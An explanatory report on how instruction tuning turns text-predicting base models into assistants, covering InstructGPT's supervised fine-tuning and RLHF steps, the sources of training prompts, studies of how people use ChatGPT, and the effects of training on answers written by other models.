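# Instruction tuning and users' needs in InstructGPT, GPT-4 and later deployed models

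## Why a text predictor does not do what its users ask

Instruction tuning is further training that turns a language model, a program that continues text, into one that carries out requests. Developers train the model on requests with example answers, collect people's judgements of the answers it produces, and adjust it towards the answers people prefer. The two main documented early systems come from the American company OpenAI. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model tuned this way, and GPT-4 followed in 2023. The details have changed since, but chat assistants still go through some version of the procedure.

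Whether an answer helped the person who asked is hard to measure, so developers mostly measure a substitute, the opinion of a paid worker who read the same request. Every stage of the training raises the question of how well that opinion matches what the user needed.

### Pretraining, prompts and examples

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model runs through an enormous body of text and at each position produces a probability for every token that could come next. The text itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. Training then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers, 175 billion of them in GPT-3) to lower the loss

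L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token that actually came at position t. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, gives the example of a model that has read "The study found that" and puts 8% on "participants". If the text does go on with "participants", the loss at that position is about 2.5. Had the model put 50% on the word, the loss would have been about 0.7.

To write text, the program picks a token from these probabilities, appends it and repeats the step until it produces a special end marker or reaches a length limit. A model at this stage is called a base model. Its probabilities come from its training text, which is mostly web pages. For example, Barolo reports that 85.3% of Dolma, an openly published collection of three trillion tokens, came from Common Crawl, an archive of the web. The formula has no term for what a reader wants, and a request enters it only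 as more text.

A base model continues the text a person gives it, which is called the prompt. With a well-chosen prompt, the continuation can be exactly what the person wanted. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) worked out the standard way to do this in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. In their method, few-shot prompting, the prompt contains solved cases, typically 10 to 100, followed by one unsolved case for the model to continue. For example, if the prompt pairs English sentences with their French translations and ends with an untranslated English sentence, a French translation is the likely continuation. One-shot prompting uses a single solved case, and zero-shot prompting uses only an instruction in ordinary language. None of the three changes the model's parameters.

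On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no solved examples in the prompt (zero-shot), 68.0% with one (one-shot) and 71.2% with more (few-shot). Its parameters, and so whatever facts they held, were the same all three times. The examples presumably helped by showing what sort of text should come next.

A long prompt can make a base model behave like an assistant. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wrote 14 fictional conversations between a person and a helpful assistant, about 4,600 words in all, and placed them before the user's input. With this prompt, the models often avoided harmful behaviour too, although none of the conversations showed a refusal. Small models did worse on other tasks with the prompt, while large ones did about as well as without it. The researchers still doubted that prompting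 would be enough, because a model that imitates a helpful character may also imply that it can do things it can't, such as book a flight.

A base model can produce an assistant's answers when its prompt looks like a transcript of an assistant's conversation, but most users type just one sentence.

### The moon landing

OpenAI published the best-known example in January 2022. The prompt was "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 responded with four more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a 6 year old. InstructGPT answered in one sentence that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back to earth for everyone to see.

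Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, explained the first result in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that GPT-3 is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage." A bare line like this one plausibly comes from a worksheet or a list of writing exercises, where one exercise follows another. By the standard of pretraining, the list is a valid continuation and may well be a better prediction than a response to the exercise.

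Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give two more cases in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the main paper on InstructGPT. When they asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 continued with three more story assignments, also in French. When they asked what a particular list does in a piece of code, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options, as on an exam, and stopped. They chose the prompts to make a point but did not select among the outputs. They add that GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time, which makes the fault one of reliability as much as ability.

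Ouyang and colleagues call the pretraining objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They also point out that making a model bigger does not by itself make it better at following instructions. This is expected, because a better predictor is also better at predicting text that doesn't answer the user, such as more questions on a worksheet. GPT-4 supports their point. When OpenAI announced it in March 2023, the company wrote that the base model "requires prompt engineering to even know that it should answer the ...", even though the model's abilities seemed to come mainly from pretraining. Prompt engineering means deliberately wording prompts to get a wanted result. "Know" is loose here, since without such wording an answer is only one of several likely continuations.

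Newer base models still show the behaviour. When Barolo ran the base and tuned versions of Ministral-3-3B, a small open model, on the same instruction, the base version continued the instruction as text. But the contrast between base and tuned models is less clear than it was in 2022. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), a growing number of developers now mix instruction data into midtraining, a late stage that comes before instruction tuning. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented family of models, describes a midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens, of which 5.0% came from Flan, a collection of language tasks phrased as instructions, and 1.1% from a set of example requests and answers first assembled for supervised fine-tuning. The developers still call the result a base model, although the mix contains about six billion tokens of instruction data.

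The training data may also include text written by other models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) could not rule this out for recent base models such as Llama and Mistral, and used an older OpenAI model, davinci-002, as a relatively uncontaminated example. A recent base model's answer to a bare question is therefore little evidence of what predicting ordinary web text would produce, and GPT-3 remains a better illustration.

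### What instruction tuning covers

Researchers use "instruction tuning" in two senses. In the narrow sense, it means training only on pairs of an instruction and a target answer. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate base models for reasoning, uses this sense and lists preference tuning, which trains on people's judgements of answers, as a separate stage. The wide sense includes both kinds of training. *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026) comes close to it when it describes instruction tuning as supervised learning, often combined with human feedback, and cites InstructGPT. From here on, this report uses the wide sense, and calls the training on example answers supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the training on judgements preference training.

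OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three steps. First, contractors called labelers wrote answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to reproduce those answers. Second, labelers ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict their preferences as a score. Third, OpenAI trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The second and third steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

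OpenAI gave customers an early InstructGPT, trained only on example answers, in January 2021, before the paper came out. They used it through the API, a paid service that lets other companies send prompts to OpenAI's models. InstructGPT became the API's default on 27 January 2022. The deployed versions used the same human feedback data as the models in the paper but, as OpenAI noted, a slightly different training method, so the published measurements do not describe the commercial product exactly. ChatGPT, which opened this kind of model to the general public, followed in November 2022, and GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI released much less detail about GPT-4, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Fortune (2023) that the main reason was competition in the field. Outsiders can therefore follow InstructGPT's training step by step, but they know GPT-4 mostly by its results.

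### Request, intent, reading and need

"Doing what the user asks" can mean several things. Suppose a tenant types, "Write a short email telling my landlord I'm moving out at the end of the month."

The literal request is the plain meaning of the words, and a single line with the date would satisfy it. The user's intent is what the tenant wanted from the answer, whether or not she wrote it down. She wants a warm email that also brings up her deposit, because she will need a reference for her next flat. The labeler's reading is a third person's interpretation of the prompt. A labeler who sees only that one sentence may take it for formal notice and prefer a stiff letter with the address at the top. The user's need is what would actually help her. Her lease requires two months' notice, so the most useful advice would be to check the notice period before she sends anything. No single email is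 best by all four standards, and by the last one she hardly needs an email until she has checked.

OpenAI aimed at the second of these targets and measured the third. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to do their best to infer what the user wanted, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. The instructions for the final evaluations went beyond literal obedience, and counted it as helpful to answer "the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it". But the labelers had not written the customers' prompts and could not see how the answers would be used. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the labelers could be wrong about what a user intended. The tenant's lease would appear in such data only if a labeler happened to think of it.

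Newer systems still face a gap between what users request and what they need. *XYEval* (2026) studies this gap in AI agents, models that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Programmers call it the XY problem. A user has a goal Y, chooses a flawed way X of reaching it, and asks only for X. The paper argues that an agent can carry out X faithfully and still fail to understand its user. It draws on the communication model of Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver (1949), which separates the accurate transmission of symbols from the conveying of meaning and from the effect on conduct. An agent that takes X literally receives the symbols accurately but misses the user's meaning and doesn't produce the effect the user wanted.

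That reply is convincing when the user would drop X as soon as someone pointed out the flaw, as the tenant surely would. It is weaker when the user has reasons that the model cannot see. Askell and colleagues give the example of a person who asks how to build a website in assembly language, a very low-level way of programming, and write that the assistant might ideally suggest a different approach. That is good advice for most people, but the person could be doing a course exercise. Mentioning the better approach and leaving the choice to the user works in both cases, whereas silently replacing the request would fail the person doing the exercise.

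### Helpful, honest and harmless

The same paper supplied the criteria that OpenAI adopted. Askell and colleagues call an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, asks for details it lacks and redirects ill-informed requests. An honest one gives accurate information, does not overstate its abilities and is calibrated, meaning it is right 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory output, refuses to aid dangerous acts and takes care with advice that could have serious consequences. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria are partly subjective and can conflict.

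Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness in place of the second criterion, honesty. Honesty depends on whether a speaker believes what they say, and the researchers had no way to determine a model's beliefs, so they measured whether its statements about the world were true. They defined helpfulness as helping users solve their task, which on its face covers what users need as well as what they request, but they still measured it mainly by which answers labelers preferred.

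They also divide a user's intentions into explicit and implicit ones. The explicit intention is to have the instruction followed, as when the tenant asked for a short email to her landlord about the end of the month. Implicit intentions are left unsaid, and the paper's examples are that the answer should be truthful and should not be biased, toxic or otherwise harmful. This works well for truthfulness, since hardly anyone who asks for a summary wants invented facts in it. It works less well for harmlessness. A user who asks for an abusive message intends the abuse, so calling harmlessness one of that user's implicit intentions attributes the interest of the person who would receive the message to the user. Askell and colleagues more directly describe a conflict between helpfulness to the user and harmlessness to others.

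## Which requests the model is trained on

The earliest published form of instruction tuning used existing datasets for testing language software rather than requests from users. Researchers rewrote each entry, such as a film review marked positive or negative, as an instruction with a correct answer. A group at Google published this method in autumn 2021 with a model called FLAN, as did a group from many companies and universities with a model called T0. OpenAI instead trained InstructGPT on requests written by its labelers and customers, and in 2022 it compared the two approaches.

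### Academic datasets rewritten as instructions

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, built FLAN by fine-tuning a base model with 137 billion parameters on 62 public datasets. They sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by task, such as translation or sentiment analysis, and wrote ten templates by hand for each dataset. A template is an instruction with gaps for the data. A template for a translation dataset might produce the request "Please translate this sentence to French: 'The dog runs.'", with "Le chien court." as the target answer. Up to three of the ten templates reversed the task, so a dataset of film reviews could also yield requests to write a review.

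How many people might want a translation or a film review played no part in the mix. Wei and colleagues drew examples from dataset i with probability

pᵢ = min(nᵢ, 3000) / Σⱼ min(nⱼ, 3000),

where nᵢ is the number of examples in the dataset. Every dataset with at least 3,000 examples therefore had equal weight, and a type of request was common in training if researchers had published many datasets of that type.

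Wei and colleagues tested whether FLAN had learned to follow instructions in general by giving it types of task it had never trained on. One was natural language inference, in which a model reads a sentence and decides whether a second sentence follows from it. Before this test, they removed every inference dataset from the training mix, along with the similar paraphrase datasets. They did the same for other groups of related datasets, training a new model each time. FLAN scored higher than the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when the prompts contained no solved examples and used the best template for each dataset.

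Further experiments suggest that the gain came from both the variety of tasks and the instructions. Scores on unseen tasks mostly rose as Wei and colleagues added clusters to the training mix, and were much lower when they trained on bare inputs and outputs, without instructions. Tuning helped little where an instruction would be redundant. On seven datasets that mostly ask a model to finish an incomplete sentence or passage, FLAN beat its base model on only three. Tuning also made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks, perhaps because the training tasks used up all their capacity.

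Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, also used 62 datasets for T0, but they put out an open call for templates. They encouraged contributors to vary their style, and 36 people at 24 institutions took part. The researchers held out four types of task for testing, including inference and deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses. T0 has 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3, and it matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from those four types. Training on more templates per dataset also made the scores depend less on the wording of a request. T0 was not much bigger than the models that tuning had made worse in the FLAN experiments, but its base model had a different architecture, so size is probably not the only thing that determines whether tuning helps.

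Both groups showed that a model can learn to follow kinds of instructions it was not trained on. But the unseen tasks came from the same kind of academic datasets as the training tasks, and a computer could score the answers. Few people outside research need some of these tasks, such as judging whether one sentence entails another.

### Prompts from labelers and customers

OpenAI wanted requests from its customers, but customers seldom sent instructions to the original GPT-3. Because it was a text predictor, they had learned to type the beginning of a text whose continuation would be useful. In one schematic example from Ouyang and colleagues, a user who wants names for a baby boy starts a numbered list with Alfred and Theo and leaves the third entry blank. What people ask depends partly on the model they are using, so OpenAI could not collect many instructions until it had a model that followed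 them.

To start, OpenAI asked its labelers to write three kinds of prompts. A plain prompt was any task the labeler could think of, as long as the tasks varied. A few-shot prompt was an instruction with several solved examples, such as tweets marked positive or negative. A user-based prompt followed a use that someone had described when applying for the API's waiting list. To keep the applicants anonymous, a separate labeler first reduced their applications to vague tasks.

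OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT model on these prompts and offered it in the Playground, a web page where customers type prompts into a model. A notice there told customers that OpenAI could train later models on what they typed. The researchers removed near-duplicates by checking for long shared openings, and kept at most 200 prompts per user to preserve variety. They also filtered the training prompts for personal information and split the data by user ID, so that no customer in the test set had prompts in the training set.

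The training prompts went into three datasets, one for each step of the training:

| Training step | Written by labelers | From customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

Customers wrote only 11% of the prompts in InstructGPT's first dataset, and labelers wrote the rest. The labelers' count is somewhat inflated, because OpenAI could turn a few-shot prompt with ten solved cases into ten training examples, each with a different case left for the model to solve. Customers wrote most of the prompts only in the two later training steps. The reinforcement learning dataset had about six prompts per customer, so roughly 5,200 customers contributed to it.

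Labelers also sorted the customers' prompts in the reward model dataset by use case. The examples here are adapted from fictional ones that Ouyang and colleagues based on real prompts.

| Use | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Write a Facebook advertisement aimed at parents |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | Say who built the Statue of Liberty |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Suggest ten science fiction books |
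| Chat | 8.4% | Continue a conversation as a sarcastic chatbot |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Make a very formal text more light-hearted |
| Summarization | 4.2% | Summarize a text for a second-grade student |
| Classification | 3.5% | Rate how sarcastic a text is |
| Other | 3.5% | A fragment such as "start with where" |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | Give the moral of a story in the prompt |
| Extraction | 1.9% | List the place names in an article |

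### Testing the two kinds of data against each other

Ouyang and colleagues tuned one copy of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, two academic datasets, using about a million examples from each. Labelers then judged the models' answers to customers' prompts. They preferred InstructGPT's answer to the FLAN-tuned model's 78% of the time, and to the T0-tuned model's 79% of the time. On a seven-point quality scale, the FLAN-tuned and T0-tuned models did about as well as untuned GPT-3 with a good few-shot prompt, which two of the researchers had found in a contest that gave each of them an hour.

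The paper offers two explanations. The first is that academic datasets favour tasks that a computer can score, such as classification and question answering. These made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. The second is that it is difficult to make academic datasets as varied as real users' inputs.

Both explanations concern the requests, but InstructGPT had also gone through preference training, which the FLAN and T0 models had not. A fairer comparison is with the SFT baseline, which OpenAI trained only on example answers to about 13,000 prompts. Against this baseline, the FLAN-tuned model won 29.8% of comparisons, the T0-tuned model 26.8%, and InstructGPT 73.4%. The baseline therefore beat the academic models about as often as InstructGPT beat the baseline. Preference training accounts for part of InstructGPT's lead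 over FLAN and T0, but far from all of it.

This comparison doesn't show that customers' requests made the difference. Labelers had written 89% of the baseline's prompts. They had also written its answers, whereas the answers in FLAN and T0 came from the datasets, so the models differed in more than the requests. The test also favoured OpenAI's models, because its prompts came from the same service as InstructGPT's customer prompts and the judges came from the workforce whose answers the baseline had learned to imitate. FLAN and T0 had a similar advantage when their developers tested them on academic tasks. In a cleaner experiment, the same labelers would answer both sets of prompts and outsiders would judge the resulting models.

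The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that people's answers to a broad range of written requests trained GPT-3 better for OpenAI's customers than the academic datasets did. Ouyang and colleagues still suggest training on both kinds of data if a model is meant to follow the broadest range of instructions. Olmo 3's developers do something similar by including Flan in their midtraining mix.

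### Whose requests OpenAI collected

The customers were a narrow group. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted API users from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees, which biased the list towards people in their networks. The researchers used only prompts from the Playground, where it was easier to get consent, and left out those from customers' finished products. A developer testing a prompt for a shop's help page may want different things from the shopper who later needs help. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants people to spend as much time as possible on a platform, which those people may not want.

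An automatic classifier classified about 96% of the prompts as English, and the researchers thought the true figure might be 99% or higher. The rest were in at least 20 other languages. InstructGPT could still follow some instructions in other languages, but it often replied in English.

Splitting the data by user does not help with any of this, because it tests only whether the model works for new customers of the same kind. The researchers got similar results on prompts written for the original GPT-3, but those prompts also came from customers of OpenAI's API.

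### What people ask chatbots for

Once ChatGPT opened to the public, OpenAI could observe a far larger group of users. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and had a language model classify one message from each, so that no researcher read them. By mid-2025, about 29% of use was practical guidance, meaning advice fitted to the user, such as a workout plan for a particular runner. Writing made up about 24%, as did seeking information, which covers facts that would be the same for anybody.

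These categories differ from the ones OpenAI used in 2022, so the percentages are hard to compare directly, but the requests do look different. InstructGPT's customers mostly wanted new text, whereas about two-thirds of ChatGPT writing requests asked for changes to text the user supplied, such as edits, translations and summaries. Across all messages, 49% sought information or advice, 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something or carry out a task, and 11% only expressed a view or feeling. An estimated 73% of messages in June 2025 were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier. This shift makes the labeler's job harder, since personal advice, unlike an advertisement, often depends on facts such as the terms of a tenant's lease.

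The mix of requests also changes quickly. Between July 2024 and July 2025, writing fell from 36% of use to 24%, and seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. According to OpenAI, the balance between work and other use followed past trends in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that by August 2026 ChatGPT had more than a billion users, and that guidance, writing and information were still the most common uses. Requests involving images and other media had grown to 7.8% of messages after the release of a new image model in April. A model could not learn to handle these requests from prompts collected in 2021.

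The ChatGPT figures also have gaps. Chatterji and colleagues left out business accounts, deleted conversations, and users who were logged out, had opted out of sharing their messages for training, or said they were under 18. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which updates the figures, also leaves out Codex, the company's programming tool, and OpenAI warns that the data probably understate business and technical use. The 2025 study's figure for programming, 4.2% of messages, is therefore a poor guide to how much programming people do with AI.

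Global categories can also hide what people want in a particular place. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in another paper titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories, about 200,000 conversations. Personal use made up 55–64% of conversations in each country, and coursework was about as common as work. The researchers used software to group the conversations without preset categories and found local uses, such as translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan and religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan. OpenAI's scheme counts questions about both symptoms and religious practice as practical guidance, so a developer could match the global percentages exactly and still have no prompts about religion. The participants were online gig workers, two-thirds of them men, so the figures don't describe the four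 countries as a whole.

Some collections aim to fill such gaps. The French government runs a website, compar:IA, that gathers French-language prompts and people's preferences between models. *compar:IA* (2026) summarises an analysis of more than 175,000 conversations from the site, which found four main kinds of request: learning, advice, content generation and information retrieval. Health prompts were mostly requests for advice.

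### Public collections of conversations

Developers outside the large companies have no access to ChatGPT's logs, so many train and test their models on public collections of conversations. One of the most widely used is WildChat, whose creators offered free access to GPT models in return for permission to share the chats. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that none of the collections it uses is a random sample. People choose the platform and agree to its terms, and ShareChat, another collection, contains only conversations that someone chose to share through a public link.

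The difference from everyday use can be large. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared WildChat with 2024 conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. By the end of the periods they studied, text generation made up 11.6% of Copilot tasks and 55.3% of WildChat tasks, while simple lookups made up 49.2% of Copilot tasks and 16.6% of WildChat tasks. Copilot's connection to a search engine presumably explains many of the lookups. But WildChat conversations resembled those of Copilot's most active users more than those of its casual users, and many WildChat prompts were built from identical templates, which look more like automated processing than conversation. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat does not represent typical users.

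WildChat also contains little about any one person. It averages 1.8 conversations per user, compared with more than 400 in the complete ChatGPT histories that people have donated to researchers, according to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026). Part of the gap may arise because WildChat distinguishes users only by a scrambled internet address, and one person can have several. Even so, a developer who sees a single conversation usually can't tell whether the answer was useful or what the person asked a week later.

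Choosing conversations to match the topics of real use would not remove these differences. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a classifier to recognise which of seven public datasets a conversation came from, using only the users' words with telltale markers deleted. The classifier was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. They then took pairs of datasets and selected conversations with matching topics, purposes, kinds of follow-up and lengths. Accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points, to between 75% and 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. Similarly, another group's requests could match every row of InstructGPT's use-case table and still be quite different.

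The differences also affect evaluation. Suh and Chang trained simulated users on different datasets and had them converse with the same assistants. The assistants' scores, and the gaps between assistants, varied substantially depending on which dataset the simulated user was trained on.

HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, was the easiest of the seven to recognise, and the classifier identified 86% of its conversations. Anthropic had paid crowdworkers to converse with a model under instructions. The payment may not be why the dataset is easy to recognise, since part of it also concerns harmful answers, which is unusual. But people who are paid to think of requests may well write differently from people who need an answer, and labelers wrote most of the prompts in InstructGPT's first dataset under similar conditions.

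## Training on written example answers

For each prompt in InstructGPT's first dataset, a labeler worked out what its author wanted and wrote a suitable answer, which OpenAI called a demonstration. Labelers had to guess somewhat when a prompt contained only solved examples or the opening of a story. Ouyang and colleagues told them to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness when writing demonstrations. The researchers chose labelers partly through a writing test. Candidates answered a few sensitive prompts, and their answers needed an average rating of about 6 out of 7.

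Supervised fine-tuning then gives the model the same task as pretraining, to predict the next token, but on these prompts and answers.

### The loss on an answer

The training program joins a prompt and its answer into one text and runs the model over it. In the usual form of SFT, it counts the loss only on the answer:

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where x is the prompt and yₜ is the token at position t of the labeler's answer. The prompt affects every prediction, but the model gets no training in writing prompts.

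Suppose a prompt contains a lease and asks how much notice the tenant must give. The labeler writes "Two months' notice", which for simplicity counts as three tokens here.

| Token | Probability from the model | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| months' | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| notice | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The total loss is 2.30, an average of 0.77 per token. It equals −log(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25), the negative log of the 10% probability that the model gave the whole answer. If training raises the probability of the last token from 0.25 to 0.5, the total loss falls to 1.61.

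*Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of instruction tuning, divides the loss by the number of answer tokens in the whole dataset. Every token then has the same weight, so a 200-token answer counts 20 times as much as a 10-token one. Most of InstructGPT's demonstrations were short. The median answer had 39 tokens for customers' prompts and 18 for labelers' own prompts, although the labelers' prompts averaged 437 tokens.

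By convention, the training loss covers only the answer, but this may not be the best choice for some datasets. Shi (2025), in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, also counted the loss on the instruction. This helped most when the dataset was small or paired long instructions with short answers, apparently because the model overfitted less.

### Sixteen passes through the data

OpenAI trained its SFT models for 16 epochs, or 16 passes through all the examples. To discourage memorisation, it used dropout, randomly switching off 20% of some of the network's internal signals during training. For the largest model, it used 8 examples per adjustment to the model's weights. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, started at about 5 × 10⁻⁶ and fell to a tenth of that. Training this model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for pretraining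 GPT-3.

Developers usually decide when to stop training by measuring the loss on validation data, examples they hold out. Ouyang and colleagues found that this loss rose after one epoch, the usual sign of overfitting, but that further training improved the answers' reward model scores and human ratings.

The two results are compatible because validation loss measures how well the model predicts one labeler's exact words. For example, a new prompt might ask for science fiction books, and the labeler's list might begin with *Dune*. After one epoch, the model might give *Dune* a probability of 10% and much of the rest to text that isn't a list of books. After 16 epochs, it might give *Dune* 1% and other good books 98%. The loss on that token has doubled from 2.3 to 4.6, yet the model is now almost certain to start with a good suggestion. This may not be the whole explanation, but it shows why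 likelihood is a poor measure of usefulness when a request has many good answers.

OpenAI therefore chose its final SFT models by their reward model scores, which predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. The reward model had learned from labelers' preferences, so its scores show only that the longer training suited labelers. OpenAI began reinforcement learning with a separate model, trained for two epochs instead of 16 and with 10% pretraining text mixed in.

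Newer experiments give conflicting results on the value of repeating training examples. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned recent models on narrow tasks such as customer support. After about two epochs, validation loss rose and the judged quality of the answers stayed level. General instruction-following often got worse. In one case, an 8-billion-parameter model followed 73% of checkable instructions after two epochs and 34% after eight.

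In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and Blankevoort (2026) found that repeating examples helped greatly when the examples were long, worked-out chains of reasoning. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for 128 epochs on 400 examples and another for one epoch on 51,200, which is the same amount of training. The copy trained on 400 examples scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on difficult mathematics and science questions. Its scores stopped rising only when it had completely memorised the examples, and the researchers leave the reason as an open problem.

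### What an example answer leaves out

A demonstration shows one acceptable answer, but it doesn't show which other answers would have been as good and which would have been bad. In the lease example, the model gave "Two" a probability of 0.5. If the other 0.5 went to "2", both answers were correct. If it went to "One", the tenant had an even chance of getting a wrong answer about her notice period. The loss on that token is 0.69 in both cases, because the formula uses only the probability of the word that the labeler wrote.

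The loss also weights every word equally, regardless of how much harm a mistake would do. A probability of 0.25 for "notice", which the tenant could do without, adds 1.39 to the loss, and so does the same probability for the number of months. Over many examples, the model still learns that the number has to match the lease, because otherwise it would keep giving the correct number too low a probability, which raises the loss.

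During training, the model also predicts each token from the labeler's preceding words, but in use it has to continue from its own. If it starts with "One", the demonstration doesn't show how to notice and correct the mistake.

The labelers' abilities set a further limit. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Self-Instruct* that inventing varied tasks takes creativity and writing the solutions takes expertise. A labeler who doesn't know tenancy law can write a polite email to a landlord but won't warn the user about the notice period. The limit isn't strict, because the base model's training data may have included a lot about tenancy law, and the model may draw on it after tuning. But SFT doesn't specifically train the model to do better than the labeler. Judging an answer is often easier than writing one, which is an argument for also collecting comparisons.

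### Answers written by other models

Demonstrations are expensive, and within a year of InstructGPT's release researchers were using language models to write them. Wang and colleagues began with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. In each round, they showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the collection, six by people and two by the model, and had it write new ones. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and answers for the new instructions. A filter discarded instructions that closely resembled earlier ones, leaving 52,445.

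One of the researchers checked 200 of the resulting examples and judged only 58% of the answers correct. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data still raised its score on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, measured by overlap with reference answers. An early version of InstructGPT, trained on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 had mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop. Because GPT-3 had written the answers itself and many were wrong, it probably learned more about the form of an answer than about facts.

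Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, adapted the method to imitate a stronger model. They paid OpenAI less than $500 for 52,000 answers from text-davinci-003, one of its instruction-tuned models, and fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them. In a blind comparison, five of the student authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. Alpaca also learned to give short answers like text-davinci-003's, but it made up facts more often. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam instead of Dodoma.

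A tie in such a comparison can hide a large difference in knowledge, as Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the same training made the models worse:

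| Training data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Varied ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. The imitators did pick up its style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base model also gave a list 13% of the time, the most heavily trained imitator did so 81% of the time, and ChatGPT did so again 83% of the time when given the same prompt. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers without expertise or much time could easily miss errors in confident, well-organised text.

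The last row of the table shows that imitation closed much of the gap on that one test when given 6,000 examples of the right kind, so the study shows only that imitation failed to copy ChatGPT's abilities broadly from a modest, mixed dataset. Example answers can also affect more than style, since Kopiczko and colleagues changed scores on hard reasoning problems by double digits just by repeating a few hundred example answers in training.

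A newer model showed the same contrast between ratings and facts. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 15,000 Alpaca examples. A language model judge preferred its answers 50.5% of the time, up from 38.8% before tuning. Its accuracy on a set of factual questions started at 82.0% and ended at 79.5%, which was 7.4 points below the highest level in the experiment. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, summarise earlier research as finding that SFT changes style more than knowledge, and note that about 1,000 examples can be enough to produce a capable assistant.

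Developers now combine answers from several sources. Han and colleagues list experts and crowdworkers, stronger models, and the model being trained, whose answers the developer improves and uses for further training. The exact mix is often secret. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba hasn't released the data mixture for Qwen 3's instruction-tuned version, whereas versions of Olmo 3 from each stage of tuning are public. A single answer can also have more than one author. For their experiments, Becker and colleagues had GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, rewrite answers that volunteers had written for a public dataset.

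### Facts the base model does not have

An expert labeler or a stronger model may write an answer containing facts missing from the base model. The model then learns to make statements it has no basis for, and researchers had long suspected that this teaches it to hallucinate, or present false statements as fact.

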